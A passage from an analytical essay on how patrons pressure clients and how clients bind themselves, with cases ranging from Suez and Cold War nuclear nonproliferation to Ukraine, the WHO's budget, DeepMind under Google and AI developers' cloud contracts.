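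Schelling's other examples are more realistic. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that anything below $2 would be a failure, and then they can't settle for less without losing their posts. American officials negotiating over how another government will use US aid are in a stronger position if Congress has fixed the terms by law and won't meet in time to change them. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw this idea in practice throughout five years of negotiations over foreign aid and military matters. The aid example also shows that patrons can bind themselves. If both sides bind themselves to positions that don't overlap, they reach no agreement.

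If the constitution in the game about the corrupt generals lets only parliament dismiss a general, and parliament won't, the government can no longer comply. The patron gets 5 from keeping quiet and 4 from continuing support after a refusal, so the effect depends on what it gets from cutting off support.

| Patron's value of cutting support | Result if the client can concede | Result if it can't |
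|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patron keeps quiet; client gets 10 | Patron keeps quiet; client gets 10 |
| 4.5 | Client complies and gets 6 | Patron keeps quiet; client gets 10 |
| 6 | Client complies and gets 6 | Patron cuts support; client gets 0 |

The rule makes no difference when the patron's threat was empty. It helps when the patron would punish a refusal but would rather leave things as they are than end the relationship. If the patron would rather leave than put up with the generals, the rule makes the client lose all of the patron's support.

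### Approval at home

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) applied this idea to governments. A government negotiates with foreigners and, separately, with its own parliament, parties, unions and voters, who can refuse to ratify a deal or carry it out. Putnam called the set of deals they would approve the win-set.

For example, suppose a lender wants a government to cut spending, and the lender's board will accept no cut smaller than 4 per cent.

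| Approval the government needs | Largest cut it could get approved | Possible agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8% | 4% to 8% |
| Two-thirds majority | 5% | 4% to 5% |
| Unanimity | 3% | None |

Needing two-thirds instead of a simple majority saves the government from the deepest cuts. Needing unanimity leaves it without a loan.

The United States used its own two-thirds rule for ratifying treaties when it negotiated the Panama Canal Treaty. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the result. Putnam thinks an entrenched dictatorship is less able to make such a claim, because few people believe that domestic opinion constrains it. Thieu, who had run unopposed for president in 1971, would have had trouble convincing others that his voters wouldn't let him sign.

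Research on European negotiations partly supports the argument. Koenig and Slapin (2004) found that in the talks that led to the Treaty of Amsterdam, which amended the EU's founding treaties, governments did best if they had a hawkish parliament and moderate divisions at home, while highly divided governments did poorly. Hug and Koenig (2002) found that the need for ratification removed some issues from the same talks. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) attributes the EU's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power that its institutions give its negotiators. But none of these governments depended on the other side for its survival, so a patron might be less patient with a real client's rules.

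### What has to be true

For a rule to protect a client in this way, four things have to hold:

1. The rule binds the client.
2. The patron knows about it.
3. The client cannot easily undo it.
4. Someone outside the relation will enforce it.

Few rules are as restrictive as they seem. If the charity's deed requires it to "serve rural areas", it could close nine of its ten rural clinics, open the last one only one day a week, and still comply. People inside the client who want to concede will look for readings like this. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of West Germany's output and acted reluctant throughout. According to Putnam, he privately favoured the stimulus, and the foreign pressure helped him get it past his opponents at home.

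Patrons also have good reason to doubt what clients tell them about the clients' own rules. One British diplomat called complaining about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". Even honest claims may not convince a patron, since the negotiators at the Bonn summit were usually wrong about each other's domestic politics. To make its claim more credible, a client can publish its rule or let the patron hear from the people who enforce it. Before the summit, President Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn as part of an effort to convince Schmidt that the United States couldn't free its oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. A client can also put a trial agreement to a vote and let it fail.

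The hardest problem is that a patron can demand a change in the rule. If the charity's trustees can amend the deed, the foundation can tell them to amend it and then close the clinics. The rule then protects the charity only as much as amending it would hurt. In the game, let c be the cost to the client of changing its rule. Complying is now worth 6 − c, and refusing is worth what it was before. If p is again the chance of a cut, the client complies when

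p > 0.4 + c / 10

If c is 2, the client holds out until a cut is 60 per cent likely instead of 40, and if c is 6 or more, it never complies. A rule that is moderately hard for the client to change is therefore worth having against a patron that may be bluffing, but it does little against one that clearly isn't.

Putnam notes that negotiators may insist that the other side secure some room at home for concessions before talks begin. Congress once failed to approve a change in customs rules that American negotiators had already agreed to. To reassure its partners, the United States then loosened its approval procedure with a 1974 trade act that guaranteed future deals a straight vote for or against.

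Sometimes the rule only needs to outlast the negotiation. In one version of Schelling's example, the buyer is an agent whose directors can't meet again for several months. A rule that takes six months to change will defeat a demand with a three-month deadline, as long as the client can survive those months without the patron's money.

If the client can't change its rule, the patron can approach whoever enforces it. Schelling saw this weakness in his own example. The person who took the buyer's bet gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel it. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that the seller couldn't afford to approach them all, or using a third party whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

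In 1977, the IMF's negotiator in Italy dealt directly with the unions and left-wing parties that opposed the Fund's demands for austerity. The Fund then kept its short-term demands but rewrote its proposal around long-term investment and recovery, and for a while won the Communists' support. A patron can therefore sometimes leave a rule in place and persuade the people who uphold it.

### Who can undo each device

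These premises suggest comparing devices by who can undo them, since that is where a determined patron will apply pressure.

| Device | Who can undo it | Where a patron can push |
|---|---|---|
| Charter or articles of association | Usually members or shareholders, by vote | The voters, or the directors who advise them |
| Supermajority rule | A majority of the size it requires | The last few votes |
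| Non-voting shares | The company and its shareholders, by agreeing new terms | The next round of funding |
| Trust | The trustees, if the deed allows it, or a court | The choice of trustees |
| Statutory duty | The legislature | The legislature, if the patron is a government |
| Unrestricted grant | The donor, when the grant ends | The next grant |
| Earmarked grant | The donor | The terms of the grant itself |

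Shareholders in a British company can normally change its articles with 75 per cent of the votes. An English charity set up as a company also needs the regulator's consent to change its purposes. If rural medicine is one of those purposes, the foundation would have to persuade both the trustees and the regulator to remove it, and the regulator doesn't need the foundation's money.

A supermajority rule protects a client only while the blocking minority holds together. Thirty-four of the hundred US senators can stop a treaty. The Carter White House offered wavering senators inducements, such as public works projects, to vote for the Panama Canal Treaty. A patron could make similar offers to a client's undecided shareholders, needing only enough of them to reach the threshold.

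Unlike the other devices, non-voting shares limit the patron rather than the client. An investor without votes can't dismiss the directors, but it can refuse to put in more money, and the directors are still free to concede. A trust that chooses the directors helps with this problem if the trustees don't depend on the investor. Anthropic has used both devices, while OpenAI put a nonprofit board above its business.

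Statutory duties are probably the strongest protection against a private patron. The trustees of a company pension fund depend on the employer for contributions, but in Britain and the United States the law limits how much of the fund they may invest in the employer's business. An employer in trouble can threaten the trustees, but the trustees can't change the law. When the patron is a government, this protection may last only until the government passes a new law.

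### The World Health Organization's budget

Unrestricted money lets an organisation decide what to spend it on, a decision the funder has already made when money is earmarked. The organisation can still choose to make concessions. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, receives both kinds of money. Its member states pay membership dues, called assessed contributions, which it can spend as it chooses. It also gets voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and others, most of which are highly earmarked, according to Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*.

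Dues covered only 16 per cent of the WHO's approved budget in 2020–21. In 2022, member states agreed to raise them in steps to 50 per cent of the core budget by 2030–31, and in May 2025 they approved another increase of 20 per cent. Dues came to about $1.15 billion in 2024–25, and Devex reports that the increase adds roughly $180 million, for a total of about $1.33 billion, or 32 per cent of the $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27. Health Policy Watch's *Nations Approve WHO Membership Fee Increase as US Exit Squeezes Budget* puts the share at 40 per cent, which looks too high. On the 32 per cent estimate, about two-thirds of the budget depends on voluntary money, most of it earmarked.

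Some of the gain also comes from a smaller budget. WHO had first planned to spend $5.3 billion in 2026–27, and the same dues would have covered only about 25 per cent of that.

Earmarking left some programmes much poorer than others. In February 2026 the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told WHO's executive board that the organisation had raised 85 per cent of its base budget. But Anews' *WHO chief calls 2025 a year of stark contrasts* (2026) reports his warning that earmarked funding still created "pockets of poverty" in emergency preparedness, drug-resistant infections, health financing, climate resilience and the social causes of ill health. If WHO had ten programmes of equal size, it could reach 85 per cent with seven fully funded and three half funded, and it couldn't lawfully move the earmarked money from the seven to the three.

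Earmarking also exposed the programmes that donors favoured, because an earmark protects a programme's money from other donors and from WHO's own managers, but not from the donor that gave it. According to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*, the United States paid for 75 per cent of WHO's work on HIV and sexually transmitted diseases and about half of its work on tuberculosis. When the United States announced its withdrawal in January 2025 and froze much of its foreign aid, WHO had little flexible money to replace that funding.

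*WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports a speech in which Tedros said he wanted a WHO "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors". Higher dues should help, since no single member can attach conditions to them, but a member can still fail to pay. The United States still owed about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025 when it left, and WHO cannot make it pay.

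### Google and DeepMind

The founders of DeepMind, an AI company in London, tried to limit their future owner's power when they sold the company to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman got Google to agree not to use their technology for military purposes and to set up an ethics and safety board. They could ask for this because Facebook had also wanted to buy the company.

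In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that Google and DeepMind had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under the agreement, an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that DeepMind built. Neither company published the agreement or named the board's members.

The safety board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk took part, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google. The board doesn't appear to have met again.

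DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for legal separation. Google's 2015 reorganisation under a parent company, Alphabet, had raised the possibility of DeepMind becoming a separate company within the group. The founders came to want more independence than that, and in 2017 they told staff about a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with a structure somewhat like a charity's. They believed no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build, according to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) also lists a partial spin-out among their proposals.

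Google had little reason to agree. It was paying for the research at DeepMind, which lost £477 million in 2019, and that year the group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a book about Hassabis. *Book review*, a LessWrong article on it, describes Suleyman as the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, though the reviewer thinks he lacked political skill. Mallaby concludes that the incentives for gradualism "crumbled" once the public took to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, which left DeepMind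 further from independence. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so his book is probably a better guide to what the founders wanted than to why Google refused.

Google had agreed to DeepMind's terms, but no regulator, court or independent shareholder had both the power and a reason to enforce them. The terms were also mostly promises about Google's own conduct, so they didn't stop DeepMind's managers from conceding. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind and could replace those managers, so DeepMind was a subsidiary rather than a client in the full sense. The legal structure the founders wanted might have supplied an outside enforcer, but by then they needed Google's consent to create it. They could have insisted on such a structure before the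 sale, for example a trust with a permanent veto over military use, but Google might then have paid less or abandoned the purchase.

It is less clear how far the founders still disagreed with Google by the end. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new policy. His views may have changed in response to changes in the world or because of his eleven years inside Google.

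## When patrons succeed in forcing compliance

Google could end DeepMind's campaign for independence by saying no, because it owned the company. A patron that doesn't own its client has to make refusal more costly than compliance. Let K be what compliance costs the client, L what the client loses if support stops, and p the chance that the patron will stop it after a refusal. The client gives way when

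p × L > K

In the game about the corrupt generals, K was 4 and L was 10, so the client complied when p was above 0.4. A patron does better when p and L are high and K is low, which suggests five conditions under which clients should give way:

- **A single source.** L is larger when the client can't get the same support elsewhere.
- **A lever that acts quickly.** The loss arrives before the client can adapt or find another patron.
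- **Low cost to the patron.** This raises p, since the patron is more likely to carry out the threat.
- **A narrow and observable demand.** Conceding one thing usually costs less than conceding many, and the client can't easily pretend to have done it.
- **Weak support for refusal at home.** Leaders who concede then lose less.

### Britain at Suez

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France attacked two days later, aiming to retake the canal. On 2 November the UN General Assembly passed an American resolution calling for a ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign troops.

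Britain's weak point was its currency. The Bank of England held the pound at $2.80 by buying pounds with its dollar reserves. It tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve because it thought markets would read anything less as a sign of devaluation (Boughton 2001, *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?*). Britain had a current account surplus, so the danger came almost entirely from speculators, who sold pounds much faster once the attack began. Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, had returned from Washington in September confident of American help. Britain could also borrow from the IMF, but needed American support for a large loan.

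The cabinet agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November. Macmillan thought that would be enough, but the United States also wanted the troops out. George Humphrey, the US treasury secretary, replied that help would come when Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". On 3 December, the day before Macmillan would have to announce that reserves had fallen below $2 billion, Britain promised to withdraw its troops by the 22nd. Humphrey had been resisting a large loan, but that day he proposed an IMF package of $1.3 billion, with $561 million available immediately.

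During the Suez crisis, Britain agreed to a ceasefire four days after the UN vote but took a month to promise to withdraw. The promise is better evidence of American financial power because it came the day before Macmillan had to announce the loss of reserves, whereas Soviet threats and opposition at home also pushed Britain towards the ceasefire. The American threat was also easy to believe, because the United States only had to keep refusing new help while the reserves ran down, not take away help it was already giving.

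### South Korea's reprocessing plant

South Korea took much longer to give way, although it depended on American troops for its defence. President Nixon had cut those troops from about 61,000 to 40,000 in the early 1970s, and Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that the cut led the country's ruler, Park Chung-hee, to seek nuclear weapons. Park told scientists to build bombs by 1977, according to a secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the National Security Archive (2017) published.

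American officials detected the programme by the end of 1974. Their main demand was that South Korea cancel the purchase of a French reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, written by two White House aides in 1975, described the proposed approach. The embassy would warn that the plant put at risk an American government loan for South Korea's second nuclear power station, and would offer to support a South Korean role in a shared regional plant instead.

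South Korea held out for more than a year, partly because France was still willing to sell. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces how the United States changed that. The French atomic energy commission wanted the sale, but President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with ballistic missiles and was ready to stop the sale in return. He preferred that South Korea cancel, because breaking the contract himself would have angered his Gaullist allies. France also wanted someone to cover the $4 million its firm had already spent, and Lodal and Elliott could find no good way to pay it.

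Canada made its own reactor sale conditional on South Korea cancelling the French contract. In December 1975 the French firm told a South Korean official that Giscard was withholding approval, and South Korea cancelled the contract in January 1976. Choi and Lee conclude that it cancelled once it realised France wouldn't deliver. The United States had deprived South Korea of an alternative by offering France something better.

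South Korea gave up a plant, but some of its officials and scientists still wanted to keep the option of a bomb. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*, but this was an overstatement. South Korean officials again talked of a nuclear option in 1977, when President Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops. Lanoszka notes that South Korea broke international safeguards in the 1980s with experiments on plutonium and uranium.

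### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan gave in faster than South Korea and kept its word less well. The United States protected it against China and provided nuclear cooperation that it could withdraw. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, describes three confrontations in three years:

| Year | What worried the United States | What Taiwan promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A secret effort to obtain reprocessing technology | No more reprocessing activities |
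| 1977 | Suspicious work at its nuclear research institute | To redirect the institute's research |
| 1978 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment | Not to develop any nuclear device |

In 1976 Taiwan made the promise within about a week of the formal American protest. Its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, offered to house American scientists at Taiwan's expense. He complained that Washington was treating Taiwan in a way "which few other countries would tolerate", but he let the inspectors in.

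The work continued anyway. The CIA recruited agents inside the institute, and in January 1988 the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, disappeared with his family. American officials then found a facility for handling radioactive material, which violated Taiwan's earlier promises. They made Taiwan dismantle it and shut down its research reactor. Chiang, by then president, had just died, and ABC17 News reports that the Reagan administration took advantage of his death to press his reformist successor, Lee Teng-hui.

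About twelve years therefore passed between Taiwan's first promise and the reactor's closure. Like the Spanish viceroys, Taiwan said it would obey but did not. Unlike them, it hid its disobedience, and its scientists kept working. An American inspector could check whether a reactor was running much more easily than he could tell whether a government intended to build a bomb.

### Does threatening to abandon an ally work?

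Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that security guarantees alone don't stop allies from seeking nuclear weapons, because an ally in danger can never be sure that its patron will stay. The patron must threaten to abandon the ally if it pursues the weapons and promise to keep protecting it if it complies. How well this works depends on how much the ally relies on the patron militarily.

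Gerzhoy tested this on West Germany from 1954 to 1969, using archival documents and historians' work. West Germany was interested in nuclear weapons despite having hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil, and renounced them only after American threats and assurances. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. So reassurance often wasn't enough, but the detailed evidence that threats work comes from one country.

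In *Article Review 50*, Miller (2016) finds the article's West German evidence convincing but says it is unclear what counts as an assurance. West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons revived after the United States dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, so troops and consultation may not have been enough. Miller also asks why clients that can expect this pressure start programmes at all.

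Lanoszka's more basic objection is that if fear of abandonment makes an ally want the bomb, threatening to abandon it should make it want the bomb more. Having studied West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail, Lanoszka thinks economic and technological dependence gives the patron a better lever. The claim that Washington threatened to end its alliance with South Korea rests mostly on interviews from decades later. According to the British ambassador's note from the time, his American counterpart had orders to threaten to end economic aid and remove American nuclear weapons from the country. That was a serious military threat, but it fell short of abandonment. South Korea imported more than half its energy by the early 1970s and needed reactors, so the loan was a strong lever. Miller (2017) argues more generally in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civil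 nuclear programmes leave countries more exposed to sanctions.

Studies of individual disputes may also miss most of the effect of pressure. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) combined statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 with a dataset of American sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It found that after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but deterred countries from starting new ones.

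Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea. The other five are less dependent, so they start programmes and ignore the sanctions that follow. A count of imposed sanctions would show no successes in five attempts, although the threat of sanctions had stopped 15 of the 20 governments. Those 15 would be complying in anticipation, like the silently obedient charity. Lanoszka doubts that the South Korean and Taiwanese cases warned others, because the United States applied the pressure quietly. But the laws Congress passed were public, so Miller's argument doesn't depend on those two cases being widely known.

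### Ukraine after March 2025

On 3 March 2025, days after a public argument between President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky in the White House, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, and soon paused intelligence sharing too. The Trump administration wanted Ukraine to commit to negotiations with Russia. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, provided that Russia also accepted it, and the United States restored both kinds of support.

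Ukraine gave way in eight days but conceded fairly little. It would have to stop fighting only if Russia did, and Russia didn't agree to the full ceasefire. In April Ukraine also signed an agreement that gave the United States a share of future mineral revenues but didn't include the repayment of past aid that Trump had demanded.

Ukraine has refused a much larger demand, to withdraw from the part of the Donbas region in its east that its army still holds. In February 2026 American mediators were proposing that Ukrainian troops leave and that the area become a demilitarised "free economic zone", according to Liberal.gr's *Ο ουκρανικός λαός δεν αποδέχεται μία συμφωνία παραχώρησης εδαφών στη Ρωσία*. Zelensky would discuss a withdrawal only if Russian troops pulled back by the same distance, and he rejected Russia's claim to sovereignty. He said any deal would go to a referendum and that Ukrainians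 would vote down a simple withdrawal.

By November the United States was offering more in return. Zelensky objected that it wanted a clear answer on Donbas in exchange for guarantees only "similar" to NATO membership (DeCamp, 2026, *Zelensky Rejects Idea of Ceding Donbas Amid Russia-Ukraine Talks in Abu Dhabi*). American negotiators then asked for the first time whether Ukraine would leave Donbas if it joined NATO. Zelensky said that if Western countries confirmed specific guarantees, he would ask Ukrainian society, because "I have no right to make that decision on my own" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US proposes Ukraine cede territory in exchange for joining NATO*). In early December the talks were continuing and Ukraine had not agreed to withdraw.

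Ukraine's constitution requires a national referendum on any change to the country's territory, so Zelensky is using a real rule of the kind Putnam described. But he opposes the withdrawal himself, which makes it hard to say how much the rule matters.

The United States could have stopped intelligence sharing again, but its envoys assured senators in December that it had not, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Trumpův muž popsal detaily jednání s Putinem. Třem klíčovým věcem se vyhnul* (2026). A long cut would harm Washington more than a week's pause did, since it could bring about a Ukrainian defeat. It would also face resistance at home. Інше ТВ's *Кушнер і Віткофф зустрілися з безпековиками Британії, Франції та Німеччини* (2026) reports that on 2 December, 38 members of Congress from both parties asked Trump to remove one of the envoys, Steve Witkoff, whom they accused of repeatedly giving way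 to the Kremlin. European governments have been paying for American weapons for Ukraine since the summer of 2025, so stopping deliveries would now also mean turning away paying allies.

### Afghanistan's refusal and the American withdrawal

In November 2013 Afghanistan and the United States agreed on the text of a security pact that would let American troops stay after 2014. The United States was paying most of the cost of the Afghan army and police. An assembly of about 2,500 Afghan notables approved the text and urged President Hamid Karzai to sign it within weeks. He refused, demanding an end to American raids on Afghan homes and help in starting peace talks. American officials said they would have to plan for a complete withdrawal, and President Obama repeated this to Karzai by telephone in February 2014.

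Karzai never signed. The law barred him from another term, and American troops were due to stay until the end of 2014, by which time he would have left office. Any loss from his refusal would therefore fall mainly on his successor. Ashraf Ghani took office on 29 September 2014, and his government signed the next day.

Karzai's refusal had little to do with the American withdrawal in 2021. The United States had promised the Taliban in February 2020 that it would withdraw, in an agreement that Ghani's government had no part in negotiating. The agreement also called for the release of up to 5,000 Taliban prisoners held by Ghani's government. Ghani refused to release them, and in March the United States announced a $1 billion cut in aid. He released the prisoners over the next six months. American troops withdrew anyway, and Kabul fell in August 2021. The US government's inspector general for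 Afghan reconstruction later judged that the decision to withdraw troops and contractors was the most important cause of the Afghan army's collapse.

Afghanistan kept its autonomy under Karzai and lost its patron under Ghani, who had been more compliant.

### Which conditions hold up

The table gives rough judgements on whether each condition was present.

| Case | Single source | Quick lever | Low cost to patron | Narrow, observable demand | Weak support for refusal | Result |
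|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1956 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Gave way |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Once France wavered | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gave way |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Mostly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Agreed, then evaded |
| Ukraine, ceasefire | For intelligence | Yes | For a short pause | Yes | Yes | Gave way |
| Ukraine, Donbas | For intelligence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused |
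| Afghanistan, 2013–14 | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Refused |

Six cases can't separate the effects of five conditions, but they can show where a condition fails.

The South Korean case is the best evidence that clients comply when they have a single source of support, because the client and the demand stayed the same while the alternative disappeared. But Karzai still refused, even though Afghanistan had no other patron who could pay for its army. There is also fairly good evidence that pressure works when the patron loses little by applying it. In the successful cases, the United States used measures that stopped short of ending the relationship, such as withholding a loan or briefly pausing support, so it could act without losing the client.

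These cases suggest that a lever can force compliance even if it works slowly. South Korea and Taiwan gave way to levers that would have taken years to do their full damage. A faster lever seems to make a client give way sooner, as in 2023, when OpenAI's board reversed its decision to dismiss the chief executive within five days. Speed matters most when a leader can expect to leave office before the damage arrives, as Karzai could.

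Making a demand narrow and observable also did not ensure compliance, because a precise demand can still require the client to give up a great deal. Clients resisted demands to sign a single document and to withdraw from Donbas, even though compliance with either would be easy to observe. Observability did affect whether compliance lasted. Taiwan could break promises about its intentions much more easily than it could reverse the closure of its reactor.

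Whether a demand has support at home helps explain why Ukraine accepted a ceasefire but refused to leave Donbas. Burr likewise thinks authoritarian rule left Taiwan's leaders freer to concede. Karzai is a counterexample, because he refused to sign even though the assembly he had called wanted him to.

The list also leaves out Gerzhoy's point about assurance. Let q be the chance that the patron will withdraw its support even if the client complies. The client then gives way only when

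(p − q) × L > K

With K at 4 and L at 10, compliance has to reduce the chance of losing support by more than 40 percentage points. If the patron is 70 per cent likely to leave even when the client complies, the threat of a certain cut-off won't persuade the client, because compliance reduces the chance of losing support by only 30 points. The United States backed a large IMF loan for Britain the day Britain promised to withdraw, and it agreed to resume intelligence sharing with Ukraine the day Ukraine accepted the ceasefire. Ghani couldn't get that kind of assurance, because the United States had already promised the Taliban that it would leave. He still released the prisoners, perhaps because he needed the money for as long as it lasted.

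## What cloud companies and investors hold over AI developers

An AI developer that gets computing capacity and money from a cloud company may also reach many of its customers through that company. Any of these three kinds of support could matter when the developer makes a safety decision, meaning a choice to test, restrict, delay or withhold a model, or to limit its use, because of possible harm. A few contract terms give the cloud company some say over such a decision, but most only increase what the developer would lose in a dispute with it.

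The fullest account of these contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), in which staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The commission used its legal powers to demand documents from all five companies. The companies supplied information only until September 2024, so the private evidence is now more than two years old. Staff also blacked out or anonymised much of it to protect trade secrets, and they often describe a term without naming the companies that agreed to it. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

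Two commissioners supported the report only in part. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, joined by Andrew Ferguson, dissented from the section on how the partnerships might affect competition. Ferguson also issued his own statement. Holyoak valued the detail about the partnerships and suggested studying whether such contracts might include design requirements that restrict what AI products let people say. Such requirements would let a patron shape a model's behaviour by contract, but Holyoak raised this as a question and gave no example.

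### Terms that could affect a release

At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. The redactions hide which subjects the consultation covered, and staff note that companies varied in how much they used these rights. Advance notice doesn't let a cloud company block a decision, but if the company learns early of a plan to withhold a model, it can object, or offer something in return for the model's release, before the developer publicly commits to the plan.

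Parity requirements affect safety decisions more clearly than any other contract term. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model itself before launching it there. One cloud company called simultaneous access to models and updates its "core ask".

The parity term limits how a developer can stage a release. For example, it would rule out selling a new model only through the developer's own service for a month, watching how people misuse it, and then offering it more widely. The developer could still withhold the model from everyone, or launch it everywhere at once with the same restrictions.

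Exclusivity affects safety decisions less directly, by removing the developer's alternatives. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, although the two companies have since changed their terms. Other partnerships restricted how the AI developer involved could work with rival cloud providers.

### Ties that make a quarrel expensive

The cloud companies also have a financial interest in what the developers sell. The FTC staff describe large equity stakes and, in several partnerships, a share of revenue. If a cloud company receives 10 per cent of a developer's revenue and the developer withholds a model that would have earned $1 billion, the cloud company loses $100 million. It therefore has a reason to object, although the revenue share does not give it the right to decide whether to release the model.

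Much of the money invested comes back to the investor. In 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Staff call this "circular spending". One cloud company wrote that it had little to lose from building capacity for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money. Having other uses for the capacity also makes a threat to withdraw it easier to believe.

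Depending on the partnership, the cloud companies also had access to their partners' models, development methods, customer numbers or weekly revenue trends. In at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working inside the other. A developer whose patron's engineers work in its offices can't rely on the patron's ignorance, as the charity did in Aghion and Tirole's model, and would find it hard to hide that it was holding back a finished AI model. The patron may also learn enough to do without the developer. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing capacity and data to continue the work.

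Finally, moving to another cloud is slow. Developers can use the AI chips that Amazon and Google design only through those companies' clouds, and software that works directly with one kind of chip usually has to be rewritten for another. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. Changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving in December 2020, 17 months later.

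### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, gives more recent figures for the company. Many of Anthropic's contracts are take-or-pay commitments, which require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Most of the amounts below come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The dates for Amazon and SpaceX come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the figure for Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, comes from a Wall Street Journal report on a draft.

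| Supplier | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion | Minimum payments through 2033, used or not |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Minimum payments from May 2026 to April 2036, used or not |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Minimum payments, used or not |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Equipment leases |
| SpaceX | $120.5 billion | The most Anthropic would pay, into 2029; either side may cancel earlier |
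| Nscale and Lambda | $86 billion | The most Anthropic would pay to rent Nvidia chips, through 2033 and 2034 |

The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $269.4 billion. All six rows add up to about $637 billion, which matches the figure for named contracts in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

Other totals in the press count different things. The Wall Street Journal's figure of around $450 billion covered cloud agreements in the draft, which listed lower amounts for Google and Microsoft. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters, gives at least $518 billion over ten years, with about 80 per cent under contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for regardless of use. The AI newsletter thezvi puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. That is close to the table's total plus the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic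 expects to spend on further capacity using Google's chips, to be delivered from 2028 to 2031.

These commitments reduce Anthropic's leverage as well as its freedom. A customer that can leave next month can threaten to do so, but Anthropic must pay Google a minimum even if it would rather use another cloud. It is like a patron that has paid its client in advance. In return, Anthropic gets a claim on scarce capacity that it might not have been able to secure on easier terms. The fixed payments also make delaying a model more expensive, which may or may not affect Anthropic's decisions.

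### Customers and money

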